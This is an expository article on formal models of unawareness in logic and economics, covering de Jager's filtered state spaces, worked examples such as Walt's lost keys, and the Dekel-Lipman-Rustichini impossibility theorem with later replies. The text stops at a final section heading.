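# Filtered state spaces: formal models of what an agent does not consider

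## Possible worlds, uncertainty and unawareness

Awareness structures are formal models of agents who have not considered every possibility. Logicians, computer scientists and economists use them to represent a kind of ignorance that ordinary models of belief leave out. A person may fail to believe something because the evidence is mixed, which is uncertainty, or because the question has never occurred to them, which is unawareness. One way to model unawareness is with a filtered state space. The modeller starts from a full set of possibilities, removes those the agent has never thought of, and merges those the agent does not tell apart.

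*Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Computer scientists took up the subject to find logics for people and machines with limited reasoning, who do not draw every consequence of what they believe. Economists wanted to model a narrower case, in which an agent reasons faultlessly about everything they can conceive of but cannot conceive of everything. Economists also had a practical interest in the subject. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) points out that unforeseen contingencies may keep people from writing the contracts that economic theory predicts.

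### The lost keys

*Now that you mention it, I wonder* (de Jager, 2009) uses a story to show what an ordinary model of belief misses. Walt is late for a job interview and cannot find his keys. He has looked in his pocket, on the nail behind the door and beside the phone three times, and is staring into his coffee when Pat asks whether he left them in the car when he came in drunk the night before. Walt slaps his forehead and runs to the car. The keys are not there either (Pat finds them in the dishwasher that afternoon), but the important part of the story is Walt's reaction to Pat's question.

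Just before Pat speaks, Walt has not considered that his keys might be in the car. This differs from both disbelief and uncertainty. Someone who had already searched the car would believe the keys were not there, and if Pat asked, she would answer that she had looked. Someone who remembered driving home but had not been outside yet would be unsure, and if he was in a hurry he would go and check. If Walt had been unsure, he would have tried the car instead of going through his pocket a third time. If he had ruled the car out, Pat's question would not have helped him. De Jager notes that a question about his pockets would only have got the reply that he had checked there.

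Walt still behaves as if the keys could not be in the car. De Jager's explanation is that Walt believes the keys can only be in his pocket, on the nail or by the phone. This belief implies that they are not in the car, but Walt can hold it without thinking of the car.

Walt's failure to consider the car is different from thinking it extremely improbable that the keys are there. Franke and de Jager observe in *The Relevance of Awareness* that an agent can entertain a possibility and give it probability zero. Someone who thinks of the car and dismisses the idea as ridiculous is still aware of the car. Awareness is also symmetric in a way that belief is not: anyone who can think that the keys are in the car can think that they are not. And Schipper treats awareness as all or nothing, so Walt's unawareness can't be represented as a very low degree of confidence.

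### States, events and formulas

Modica and Rustichini, in *Unawareness and partitional information structures*, argue that simple uncertainty is a poor model of ignorance because a large part of ignorance is being unable to describe the states of the world completely. A state, or possible world, is one complete way things could be. In a formal model "complete" has a modest meaning: the state settles every atomic formula, that is, every basic sentence letter in the model. Take two letters, c for "the keys are in the car" and r for "it is raining". They give four states:

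| State | Keys in the car (c) | Raining (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

An event, which philosophers usually call a "proposition", is a set of states. The formula c expresses the event {1, 2}, the set of states in which it is true, and r expresses {1, 3}. "Not" takes the complement of a set, "and" the overlap of two sets, and "or" their union, so "r or c" expresses {1, 2, 3}. An event does not keep the structure of the string of symbols that expresses it, so nothing about the set {1} shows that it came from the conjunction "c and r".

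Treating formulas that are true in the same states as the same event is usually harmless, but it causes a problem for awareness. "The keys are in the car or they are not" and "it is raining or it is not" are both true in all four states, so they express the same event, {1, 2, 3, 4}. But Walt, looking out of the kitchen window, can easily have the weather in mind and not the car. De Jager suggests that if Walt tried to recite everything he believed, he would not even mention that the keys are in the car or they are not. So Walt seems to be aware of the event {1, 2, 3, 4} because he is thinking of the rain, but also unaware of it because he is overlooking the car.

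One solution is to attach awareness to formulas, or to the vocabulary in which they are written. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep it attached to events. In their example, an agent who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can conceive of there being a sheep and there being no sheep. No state makes that true, so the event is the empty set, which is also the event of there being a black hole and there being no black hole. The agent can therefore conceive of a conjunction about black holes but not of either conjunct. Fritz and Lederman conclude that the principle at fault is that awareness of a conjunction brings awareness of its parts, which most of the literature accepts.

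Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, argues that unawareness is more than a puzzle about wording, even if events are all that matters. His example has four states, much like the table above. Suppose Walt has only the weather in mind and sees that it is raining. Then "it is raining or the keys are in the car" is true in every state that fits what he sees. This sentence expresses the event {1, 2, 3}, which no formula containing only the letter r can express. The four states make sixteen events, and formulas containing only r express just four of them: {1, 3}, {2, 4}, the whole set and the empty set. Walt therefore has no way to describe most of the events.

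### Knowledge and introspection

The usual treatment of knowledge starts from the states an agent cannot rule out. Write Ω for the set of all states and P(ω) for the set of states that the agent considers possible when the true state is ω. The agent knows an event E at ω if E holds throughout P(ω). Collecting the states where this happens gives the operator K:

K(E) = {ω ∈ Ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is again an event, the event that the agent knows E, so K can apply to its own results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* includes among the field's standard formulas Kφ → KKφ: whatever is known is known to be known. This is positive introspection, and for events it reads K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)). Negative introspection concerns what the agent does not know. With ¬ for the complement of an event, it reads

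¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)),

or in words, an agent who does not know E knows that she does not know it.

Positive introspection causes Walt no difficulty. He knows that the keys are not in his pocket, and to reflect on that he needs no topic he does not already have in mind. Negative introspection is just as reasonable for the person who remembers the car and has not checked it; ask him and he will say he doesn't know. But consider Walt. He does not know that the keys are in the car. By negative introspection he must then know that he does not know it, and that is a thought about the car. If he had had it, he would have been out of the door. Dekel and colleagues make the point with a man who signs a contract to have a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and it would be absurd to add that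 he knows he does not know. (The case is a real one, from the building of the economist Oliver Hart's own home.)

A small model shows where the problem enters. Let there be five states, one for each place the keys might be: pocket, nail, phone, car and dishwasher. If the keys were in any of the first three places, Walt's search would have turned them up, so at each of those states P contains that state alone. At the other two, his evidence cannot separate them:

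P(car) = P(dishwasher) = {car, dishwasher}

Let C be the event {car}. No P(ω) is a subset of C, so K(C) is empty, and ¬K(C) and K(¬K(C)) are both Ω. In every state, then, Walt knows that he does not know that the keys are in the car. A more serious problem is that in the true state, where the keys are in the dishwasher, he knows that they are in the car or the dishwasher. If he knew that, he would not still be trying to think of places to look.

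The sets P(ω) in this model partition the states into groups that do not overlap, and at each state the agent considers possible exactly the states in its group. Suppose the agent does not know E at ω, so that P(ω) is not contained in E. Every state in P(ω) has the same possibility set, so the agent does not know E at any of them. "I do not know E" therefore holds throughout P(ω), and by the definition of K the agent knows it at ω. The same argument works for any partition and any event, so every partition yields negative introspection. Modica and Rustichini (1999) define awareness so that it is equivalent to negative introspection, and under that definition an agent with a partition is aware of every event.

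The modeller cannot represent Walt's failure to think of the car just by striking it from P. In the five-state model, P(dishwasher) would then contain only the dishwasher, so Walt would know where his keys are. Striking the dishwasher too would leave the empty set, which is contained in every event, so Walt would know everything, including contradictions. At an earlier moment, when he has tried only his pocket and still has the nail and the phone to check, striking the car gives a sensible set, {nail, phone}. But the pocket and the car are missing from it in the same way, although Walt has looked in his pocket and never thought of the car. De Jager attributes the problem to ordinary possibility sets having only one way to leave a state out, when Walt's case needs two. Filtering records which states he has in mind separately from which of those he has ruled out. Giving up partitions while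 keeping a single standard state space is not enough, for reasons that Dekel and colleagues formalised in an impossibility theorem.

### Inattention and missing concepts

Walt knows perfectly well what a car is. Darwin, when he proposed natural selection, was unaware of DNA in a deeper way, because he had no such concept. Both are cases of unawareness in the sense that the thing was not in view, and de Jager uses "attention" and "awareness" more or less interchangeably while remarking that "inattention" better suits people like Walt. (Attention here is not a spotlight that leaves one thing when it moves to another. When Walt remembers the car he does not forget the nail.)

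Fritz and Lederman distinguish being unable to conceive of something from merely not considering it by testing whether the person understands the words for it in any language. Someone who cannot conceive of it does not. Walt understands Pat immediately, so a question is enough to send him outside. A question about DNA would not have been enough for Darwin, who would have needed an explanation of what DNA is. Elliott imagines an agent named Iggy, from an isolated tribe in a jungle, and a proposition about the habitat of the eastern grey kangaroo. Iggy neither believes nor doubts the proposition. He has not suspended judgement on it either, because that requires entertaining it and finding too little reason to decide either way, and Iggy lacks the means to entertain it. Elliott keeps the word "unaware" for such cases, and by that standard Walt was aware of the car all along.

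Nobody can attend to a thing without the concepts for it, but one can have the concepts and still not attend to it. This difference affects which principles one can accept. Schipper finds it natural that knowledge should imply awareness. It is hard to disagree if awareness means having the concepts, but the principle looks false if awareness means attention. Fritz and Lederman point out that you know there are more than four stars in the universe, but you were probably not attending to the number of stars until someone brought it up.

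To be aware of something in the technical sense is to have the question in mind, whatever one thinks the answer is. In ordinary English, "I was aware of the red traffic light" usually means that the driver knew the light was red. Some authors have also used "awareness" to mean the ability to work things out, which is a separate matter. A detective might understand every word of a very long logical truth about a dog in the night and still be unable to work out that it is true. The detective may have overlooked nothing and still lack the computational ability to reach the answer.

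### Implicit and explicit belief

Walt still acts as though he believes the keys are not in the car. The literature accounts for this by distinguishing implicit from explicit belief. An agent implicitly believes whatever holds in every state that the agent has in mind and has not ruled out, whether or not the agent could put it into words. An explicit belief is an implicit belief expressed by a formula of which the agent is aware. When Walt has checked his pocket and is on his way to the nail, the keys are on the nail or by the phone in every state he has in mind and has not ruled out. He therefore implicitly believes that they are not in his pocket and that they are not in the car, but only the belief about the pocket is explicit.

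On this usage every explicit belief is also an implicit one, which de Jager admits is a little awkward, since in ordinary speech "implicit" suggests "not explicit". The usage also covers a huge number of beliefs that nobody ever thinks about. In de Jager's example, the driver who stamped your bus ticket this morning believed that you were not a lizardman from Mars in disguise. That you were one was false in every state the driver had in mind, just as "the keys are in the car" was false in every state Walt had in mind, although the driver had never considered the idea. The driver will still hold this belief if someone mentions Mars, whereas Walt lost his when Pat asked her question, even though the question gave him no evidence about where the keys were.

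## Filtering a background model through limited awareness

Franke and de Jager record the agent's evidence and attention separately to distinguish what Walt has ruled out from what he has never thought of. They then combine the two records to work out the agent's beliefs. They published a first version in 2007 and continued the joint work until 2011. De Jager's dissertation, which appeared between those dates, contains a more general version.

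### Information and awareness

The construction starts from a background model, the full model with every distinction the modeller includes. Write W for its set of states, which has the role that Ω had in the definition of knowledge. W does not depend on what the agent has thought of. Walt's background model has a state in which the keys are in the car, although the car has not crossed his mind. (Whether a background model stands for reality or for the modeller's own limited view of it is a question of interpretation.)

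The information set σ is the set of states in W that the agent's evidence does not rule out. It does not depend on the limits of her attention, so it contains every state she would hold possible if she considered all of W. When Walt finds his pocket empty, the pocket state drops out of σ, but the car state remains because nothing he has seen counts against it. As long as an agent's evidence is correct, σ contains the true state.

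The limits on attention go into an awareness state α, which is a pair:

α = ⟨X, v⟩

X is the set of atomic formulas the agent does not attend to, and v gives formulas in X truth values, which are the agent's assumptions. The awareness vocabulary Q is the set of all atomic formulas outside X. For Walt, X contains "the keys are in the car" and "the keys are in the dishwasher", and v makes both false.

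The modeller has to specify v as well as X, because what people overlook does not determine what they assume about it. De Jager gives the example of arriving at work without thinking about locks. You assume that your key will open your own office but not the others in the hallway. You attend to neither question, but v makes "my key opens my office" true and "my key opens the other offices" false.

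A state belongs to the entertained set if it agrees with all the assumptions:

W_α = {w ∈ W : w gives p the value v(p), for every p to which v assigns a value}

The filtered state is the overlap of this set with the information set, and it serves as the agent's belief set B:

B = σ ∩ W_α

A state the agent has considered and rejected is in W_α but not in σ, whereas one she has overlooked is outside W_α and may well be in σ.

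New evidence can only shrink σ. When the agent starts attending to a formula, the formula drops out of X and v, so states have one fewer assumption to agree with, and W_α either grows or stays the same. B can therefore gain states as well as lose them. It could not gain states in a model where the agent's beliefs change only because evidence eliminates possibilities.

### The keys in five places

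Let W be the five states used earlier, one for each place the keys might be, and let each share its name with an atomic formula that is true only there. (Five formulas could be true or false in 32 combinations, but the keys are in exactly one place.)

Before Walt starts looking, he has no evidence, so σ is all of W. He assumes that "car" and "dishwasher" are false, which leaves W_α = {pocket, nail, phone}, and B is the same set. Then he finds his pocket empty. Now σ is {nail, phone, car, dishwasher} and B is {nail, phone}. The pocket and the car are both missing from B, but only the pocket is still in W_α.

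If Pat now asks Walt about his pocket, nothing changes, because he already attends to "pocket" and his evidence has ruled it out. If she asks about the car, "car" drops out of X, W_α becomes {pocket, nail, phone, car}, and B grows to {nail, phone, car}. The filter therefore distinguishes a question about a place Walt has already ruled out from one that gives him a new place to look.

In the story Pat speaks later, after Walt has checked all three places:

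| Moment | Information set σ | Entertained set W_α | Filtered state B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | all five | pocket, nail, phone | pocket, nail, phone |
| Pocket checked | nail, phone, car, dishwasher | pocket, nail, phone | nail, phone |
| All three checked | car, dishwasher | pocket, nail, phone | empty |
| Pat mentions the car | car, dishwasher | pocket, nail, phone, car | car |
| Car checked | dishwasher | pocket, nail, phone, car | empty |

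When Walt runs out of places to look, the filtered state is empty. This fits his behavior, since he is staring into his coffee. Pat's question doesn't change σ, because she has told him nothing about where the keys are. It changes only W_α. The car is then the only state in B, so he runs to it.

Walt is wrong, though all his evidence is correct. The true state, in which the keys are in the dishwasher, is in σ throughout but never in W_α. The calculation also makes Walt certain that the keys are in the car, which is probably more confidence than a real person would have. He is certain because he has no other state in mind, so thinking of one more possibility, such as the dishwasher, would be enough to remove his certainty.

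Because σ covers states Walt has not thought of, the modeller can predict what he will believe once he thinks of them. De Jager also uses models without this feature, which record the entertained set and the belief set directly and leave the agent's attitude to everything else open. These suit another case, in which Walt is nursing a hangover at eleven o'clock and thinks he has nothing to do all day. Pat asks how his interview went, and he realises he is half an hour late for it. In de Jager's model, Walt believes before the question that he has a hangover and no interview, and afterwards that he has both.

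A simple intersection does not give this result if Walt's information includes his memory of the appointment. In that case σ contains only states with an interview and W_α contains only states without one, so B is empty, even though Walt was comfortable until Pat spoke. To keep the filter, the modeller has to treat the memory as evidence that Walt recovers only when Pat reminds him. The keys are an easier case because Walt has not forgotten any evidence about the car, but has only failed to consider it.

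### Restriction and aggregation

Intersecting σ with W_α removes states that conflict with an assumption, and de Jager calls this kind of filtering "restriction". An agent can also overlook something by failing to tell two states apart, and the corresponding operation is "aggregation". Two entertained states are equivalent if they agree on every formula in Q, and each group of equivalent states becomes a single state in the agent's view.

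The idea of merging states comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who pointed out that a finite believer need not distinguish between all the possible worlds compatible with her beliefs. In De Jager's example, Walt does not distinguish between the exact angles at which the keys might hang from the ignition, so merging states that differ only in that angle does no harm. But states that differ in whether the keys are in the car should not be merged, because that difference matters too much to his search.

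Merging alone would give Walt a possibility he does not seem to have. "Pocket", "nail" and "phone" are all false in both the car state and the dishwasher state, so these two states would merge into the possibility that the keys are in none of the places he has thought of. Including this possibility describes Walt reasonably well after three failed searches, when, as de Jager remarks, people get a nagging sense that there must be somewhere else to look. But it fits poorly while Walt is on his way to the nail, because he still fully expects to find the keys there or by the phone.

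Restriction alone is not enough either. In an example from Franke and de Jager, a baker named Bob is deciding whether to make a cake for Alice's birthday. He is unsure whether she likes chocolate cake, the kind he has in mind, and he takes it for granted that his eggs are fresh. Alice remarks that the eggs might be off and suggests shortbread instead, which had not occurred to him. Bob can infer that shortbread does not need eggs, since her suggestion would otherwise be unhelpful. He learns this from her only because, once he thinks about shortbread, he is unsure whether it needs eggs.

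Three atomic formulas are enough to model this: c for "Alice likes chocolate cake", f for "the eggs are fresh" and e for "shortbread needs eggs". They give eight background states. At first Bob attends only to c. He assumes that f is true, but he has never thought of shortbread, so he assumes nothing about e. The function v therefore assigns a value to f but not to e, which makes it a partial function on X.

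Restriction removes the four states in which the eggs are off. The other four are:

- c, f and e are all true;
- c and f are true and e is false;
- f and e are true and c is false;
- only f is true.

Bob attends only to the formula c, so aggregation merges the four states into two pairs, one in which Alice likes chocolate cake and one in which she does not. These pairs are the two states in the decision Bob thinks he faces. Without aggregation he would face four states, some differing only in the recipe for something he has never considered baking.

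When Alice mentions the eggs, f joins Q. The four states with bad eggs enter W_α, and Bob now has four pairs, one for each combination of c and f. When her suggestion raises the question of the recipe, e also joins Q. No new background state enters W_α, but each of the four pairs splits in two.

If v had to give a value to every formula in X, Bob would have to assume either that shortbread needs eggs or that it does not. Either assumption would produce the right result after Alice's suggestion, because it disappears as soon as Bob attends to the recipe. But it would be arbitrary to have him hold either belief until someone asks about it, because his failure to make shortbread is no evidence about what he thinks goes into it. Walt's search, by contrast, is evidence for his assumption about the car.

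Aggregation would also have no effect if v were total. Any two states in W_α agree on every formula to which v assigns a value. If v assigns a value to every formula in X, two entertained states that also agree on Q agree on every atomic formula, so they are the same state (provided that no two background states have identical valuations). At the other extreme, if v assigns no values, restriction removes nothing and the agent's unawareness consists entirely of merging. Most people presumably fall in between, with assumptions about some of what they overlook and none about the rest.

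Franke and de Jager's 2007 version allowed less of this. It required the agent to have an implicit belief about every unattended formula, and merged only states that differed in the results of actions the agent was not considering. Bob's ignorance of the recipe would appear as a difference between states in how shortbread turns out if he bakes it. In the dissertation, de Jager merges any entertained states that agree on the attended formulas, and specifies the entertained set directly instead of deriving it from v.

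Specifying the set directly allows assumptions that no valuation can express. For example, someone might leave for work without thinking about her two flatmates, assuming that at least one of them will be in to sign for a parcel but assuming nothing about either one in particular. A valuation can only fix each formula separately or leave it open, but an entertained set can omit the states in which both flatmates are out. When assumptions concern single formulas, as Walt's do, v is a convenient way to write them down.

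The modeller often has to decide which operation fits a case. De Jager considers a commuter who is choosing how to travel and has not thought about a tram strike. If she is assuming that there is no strike, she gains new states when the possibility occurs to her, and her old ones stay the same. If she assumes nothing about strikes, each of her old states splits into one with a strike and one without. De Jager finds the assumption more realistic, because a tram that does not run is so different from one that does that it would be odd for the commuter to have merged the two. Merging fits better when someone does not realise that Tram 12 takes two routes, one longer than the other, and has only a rough idea of how long the trip takes.

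Someone who has begun to make a finer distinction may not act on it, so the change can be hard to detect from their behaviour. An overturned assumption is often much easier to detect. De Jager's typical sign of one is Walt slapping his forehead.

### The agent's restricted language

A formula that is true throughout B is an explicit belief if it belongs to the agent's language, which consists of the formulas built from Q with "not", "and" and "or". Take Walt just after he has checked his pocket, when B is {nail, phone} and Q contains "pocket", "nail" and "phone":

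| Formula | True throughout B? | In Walt's language? | Walt's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| not pocket | yes | yes | explicit |
| nail or phone | yes | yes | explicit |
| pocket or not pocket | yes | yes | explicit |
| not car | yes | no | only implicit |
| car or not car | yes | no | only implicit |
| nail | no | yes | none |

"Car or not car" is true in every state in W, so Walt must believe it implicitly. He does not believe it explicitly, because it contains a letter outside Q. He does explicitly believe "pocket or not pocket", even though it expresses the same event. If Pat mentions the car, Walt comes to believe "car or not car" explicitly. He no longer believes "not car", even implicitly, because the car state has entered B.

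Walt reasons perfectly within his own language. If he explicitly believes a formula, he also explicitly believes anything it logically implies that uses only letters in Q, because whatever it implies is also true throughout B. For example, he can infer "not pocket" from "nail or phone", given that the keys are in only one place. But he cannot infer "nail or phone or car", although it follows by an elementary step in logic, because "car" is not in Q.

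The language has to be part of the model because agents with different vocabularies can have the same belief set. Someone who has thought of all five places, and has found no keys in the pocket, the car or the dishwasher, also has the belief set {nail, phone}. She has the same implicit beliefs as Walt, but she explicitly believes that the keys are not in the car, and Pat's question would not change her mind.

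An explicit belief can still depend on an assumption. In 1957 the BBC programme *Panorama* reported a bumper spaghetti harvest in Switzerland, and de Jager imagines a viewer named Vera who believed it. Let s stand for "spaghetti grows on trees" and j for "the report is a joke". Vera attends to s but not to j, and assumes that j is false. Her evidence, the broadcast, rules out only the state in which the report is serious and spaghetti does not grow on trees, so her information set σ contains the other three states. She entertains only the two states in which j is false, and of these only the one where spaghetti grows on trees is in σ. Vera therefore explicitly believes s, but her evidence supports it only on the assumption that the BBC is not joking.

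If someone points out to Vera that the date is 1 April, and she starts to wonder about j, all four states enter W_α. B then contains the three states that her evidence leaves open, including the true one, in which the report is a joke and there are no spaghetti trees. B still excludes the state she had already rejected, in which the report is serious and there are no trees. Vera no longer believes in the trees, although her evidence about the harvest has not changed.

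## Why a standard state space rules out unawareness

A partition gives an agent negative introspection about every event, which rules out unawareness. An obvious remedy is to drop the partition but keep the single set of states Ω, the possibility set P(ω) at each state, and the definition of K. Several economists tried this around 1990. Dekel and colleagues examine the idea with a Sherlock Holmes story adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos.

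The household in the story has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. One night both are silent. Holmes infers that nobody has broken in, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and infers nothing. There are three states, named for the intruder:

P(human) = {human}, P(dog) = {dog}, P(none) = {human, dog, none}

These sets overlap, so they do not form a partition. On the quiet night Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he considers the state "human" possible, and in that state he would know. Negative introspection fails, and Watson seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

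Watson is unaware of {human} only on the quiet night, so the event that he is unaware of it is {none}. He never knows {none}, because even on the quiet night he considers all three states possible. "Watson does not know {none}" is therefore true in every state, and by the definition of K he knows anything that is true in every state. So he knows that he does not know that he is unaware of {human}, which means he is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may know he has overlooked something, but they find it unreasonable that he should be aware of exactly what it is.

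### The symmetry theorem

The first general result of this kind came from Modica and Rustichini (1994), in *Awareness and partitional information structures*. They define an agent as aware of E if she knows E or knows that she does not know it:

A(E) = K(E) ∪ K(¬K(E))

Modica and Rustichini also require symmetry, A(E) = A(¬E), which means that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. Watson violates symmetry because, by their definition, he is unaware on the quiet night that there has been an intruder but aware that there has been none. They proved that any agent who is unaware of some event must violate symmetry if she knows whatever is true in every state, knows whatever follows from what she knows, knows only truths, and has positive introspection.

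They worked in modal logic, but the argument is short when stated in terms of events. The steps below rearrange lemmas about sets of states from Tada's *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness* (2024). U(E) is the complement of A(E).

1. K(U(E)) is empty. If the agent knew she was unaware of E, it would follow that she knew she did not know E, and that would make her aware of E. But she knows only truths, so she would also be unaware of it.
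2. "She does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, so she always knows it. By the definition she is then aware of U(E) in every state.
3. By symmetry she is also aware, in every state, of the complement of U(E), which is A(E).
4. Where she is aware of E, positive introspection lets her know that she is. Anywhere else, being aware of A(E) would require her to know that she does not know A(E). That amounts to knowing U(E), which step 1 excludes. So there is nowhere else, and A(E) is the whole space.

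Dekel and colleagues were not convinced by the definition. On the quiet night, Watson doesn't know that there is an intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know, but he does know that he doesn't know that he doesn't know. They would not call him unaware, because he still has some knowledge about intruders. If unawareness requires ignorance at every level, Watson's unawareness is symmetric after all. They therefore looked for a proof that needed neither the definition nor symmetry.

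### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Their 1998 paper leaves U undefined. U can be any operator on events that satisfies the first three axioms in this table. The other two axioms concern only knowledge.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) |
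| KU introspection | An agent never knows that she is unaware of E | K(U(E)) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | An agent who is unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) |
| Necessitation | An agent knows whatever is true in every state | K(Ω) = Ω |
| Monotonicity | If E implies F, an agent who knows E knows F | if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F) |

Under plausibility, two levels of ignorance are necessary for unawareness, as in the 1994 definition, but may not be sufficient. Plausibility fits failing to foresee something better than failing to understand it. A doctor in the 1940s did not foresee AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

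KU introspection is the condition that an agent never knows that she is unaware of an event E. If she knew this, it would be true, so she would be unaware of E. But knowing it would also bring E to mind, so she would be aware of E, and she cannot be both.

The theorem is that plausibility, the two introspection axioms and necessitation together make U(E) empty for every event E. The proof has four lines:

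1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), because K(U(E)) is empty by KU introspection and so its complement is Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

Suppose Walt is unaware that his keys might be in the car. By the first line, he is also unaware that he is unaware of this possibility. By the second, he does not know that he does not know he is unaware of it. But he can never know he is unaware of it, so "Walt does not know that he is unaware of this possibility" is true in every state. Walt knows whatever is true in every state, so he knows this too, which contradicts what we derived from the second line.

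Monotonicity can replace necessitation. The first three lines still give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), so an agent who is unaware of E does not know Ω. Every event F is a subset of Ω, so by monotonicity anyone who knows F also knows Ω. An agent who does not know Ω therefore knows nothing at all:

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F), for all events E and F.

In this version, Walt can be unaware of the car only if he knows nothing, not even that his pocket is empty.

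Any K derived from possibility sets satisfies necessitation and monotonicity, even if the sets do not form a partition, so giving up partitions is not enough to allow unawareness. Chen, Ely and Luo (2012), in *Note on unawareness*, trace the conflict to AU introspection. If unawareness means not knowing and not knowing that one does not know, and the possibility sets always contain the true state, then AU introspection is equivalent to negative introspection, and requiring it forces the sets to form a partition again.

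The result does not depend on events being sets of states. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, points out that the proof needs little more than an entailment order on events with an impossible event at the bottom. Changing what states are like therefore does not avoid the result unless one of the axioms changes too. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006), in *Interactive unawareness*, do not keep KU introspection exactly as stated, and Holliday weakens plausibility.

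### The trouble with tautologies

Schipper observes that necessitation amounts to knowing all tautologies, and if everybody knew those, mathematicians would have little left to prove. This may be a reason to drop necessitation, along with monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues show with an example that this is formally possible. They change Watson's knowledge on the quiet night so that he knows there has been no dog, {human, none}, but does not know Ω, and they make him unaware of {none} and of its complement. The plausibility and introspection axioms then all hold, and Watson is unaware of something but still knows something.

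It is a strange sort of knowledge, though. Watson is aware of the possibility of a dog and knows that there was none, but he does not know that there either was a dog or was not. Dekel and colleagues exclude such cases with an axiom they call weak necessitation: an agent who is aware of a proposition knows the obvious tautologies about it, such as that it implies itself. Every tautology expresses Ω, so for events the axiom becomes

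¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω).

Equivalently, an agent who does not know Ω is unaware of every event. By the first three lines of the proof, an agent who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. So an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of all of them, and by plausibility she knows nothing.

Weak necessitation is hard to reject as a claim about sentences. If Walt is thinking about his pocket, he surely knows that the keys are in it or they are not. But "the keys are in the car or they are not" expresses the same event, Ω, and an operator on events cannot treat the two tautologies differently. The 1998 proof relies on this. "Walt does not know that he is unaware of the car" seems to be a thought about the car, so plausibility implies that he does not know it. But as an event it is also Ω, so weak necessitation implies that he does.

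Dekel and colleagues identify two assumptions that together produce the problem. The first, "real states", is that every sentence is true or false in every state and tautologies are true in all of them. The second, "event sufficiency", is that if two sentences are true in the same states, the agent knows both or neither and is aware of both or neither. They prefer to drop real states. In a standard model, each state is both the analyst's and the agent's description of how things might be, but an agent who has never thought of the car should not have descriptions that specify whether the keys are in it.

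More recent attempts to keep a standard space and give up necessitation are limited by the monotonicity version of the theorem. Tada keeps monotonicity, positive introspection and the requirement that knowledge be true, and proves that AU introspection and symmetry are then equivalent under the 1994 definition. Unawareness is possible, but in Tada's three-state example the agent knows nothing in the one state where she is unaware of anything. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, lets P(ω) be empty at some states and redefines K so that an empty possibility set yields no knowledge instead of knowledge of everything. In those states the agent knows nothing and is unaware of every event. Rathke's model also allows unawareness at other states, but there it violates AU introspection, as Watson's does. Neither model can represent Walt, who knows a good deal about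 his pocket.

### Axioms for real states only

Fritz and Lederman accept the proof but deny that it supports the paper's title. Each line relies on an axiom holding at every state in the model, and they see no reason to require that. They call a state "real" if it represents a situation the modeller wants to describe, which is a different use of "real" from the assumption above. Other states are included only to specify what the agent does or does not know. For example, an economist studying rational traders who doubt one another's rationality may need to include states in which the traders are irrational, without predicting that they will behave irrationally.

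Dekel and colleagues have little ground to object to treating real states differently from states that exist only in the agent's view, since their own solution lets tautologies fail at the latter. Fritz and Lederman prefer to keep classical logic everywhere and let the axioms about unawareness fail at those states. If S is the set of real states, AU introspection becomes U(E) ∩ S ⊆ U(U(E)) and KU introspection becomes K(U(E)) ∩ S = ∅. Plausibility is restricted similarly.

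They also argue that KU introspection must fail somewhere. By AU introspection and plausibility, an agent who is unaware of E does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. A possible-worlds model represents not knowing something by including a state where it is false. Here that must be a state in which she knows that she is unaware of E, which KU introspection rules out if it holds everywhere.

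One model has four states, and only state 1 is real. At each state, the agent groups together the states she cannot distinguish, and she is aware of an event if it does not split any group.

| State | States she considers possible | Her groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

The event {2} splits a group at states 1, 3 and 4, so U({2}) = {1, 3, 4}. The event {1, 3, 4} also splits a group at state 1, so there the agent is unaware of her unawareness of {2}, as AU introspection requires. At state 3 she considers only state 3 possible, so she knows that she is unaware of {2}, and the same goes for state 4. K(U({2})) is therefore {3, 4} instead of the empty set, and the third line of the proof fails. At state 1, where she does not know that she is unaware of {2}, all three axioms hold for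 every event. She also knows at state 1 that she is unaware of something, because that is true in all four states, but there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of.

At state 1 the agent knows only Ω because the example is so small. If we added a fifth state that she could tell apart from the others and had ruled out at state 1, she would know an event other than Ω there, and the axioms would still hold.

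The reply succeeds against the theorem as Dekel and colleagues stated it, but it does not allow the agent's information to be modelled as a partition, because Plausibility still requires negative introspection to fail at the real state. It is also hard to say what state 3 is from the point of view of somebody at state 1 who cannot conceive of {2}. Fritz and Lederman answer that such states need no interpretation beyond their role in fixing what the agent knows and is aware of at the real state. Schipper notes, however, that economists want models that the players in a game could in principle use to reason about one another, and a player could not use this one without becoming aware of {2}.

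### Awareness of a conjunction

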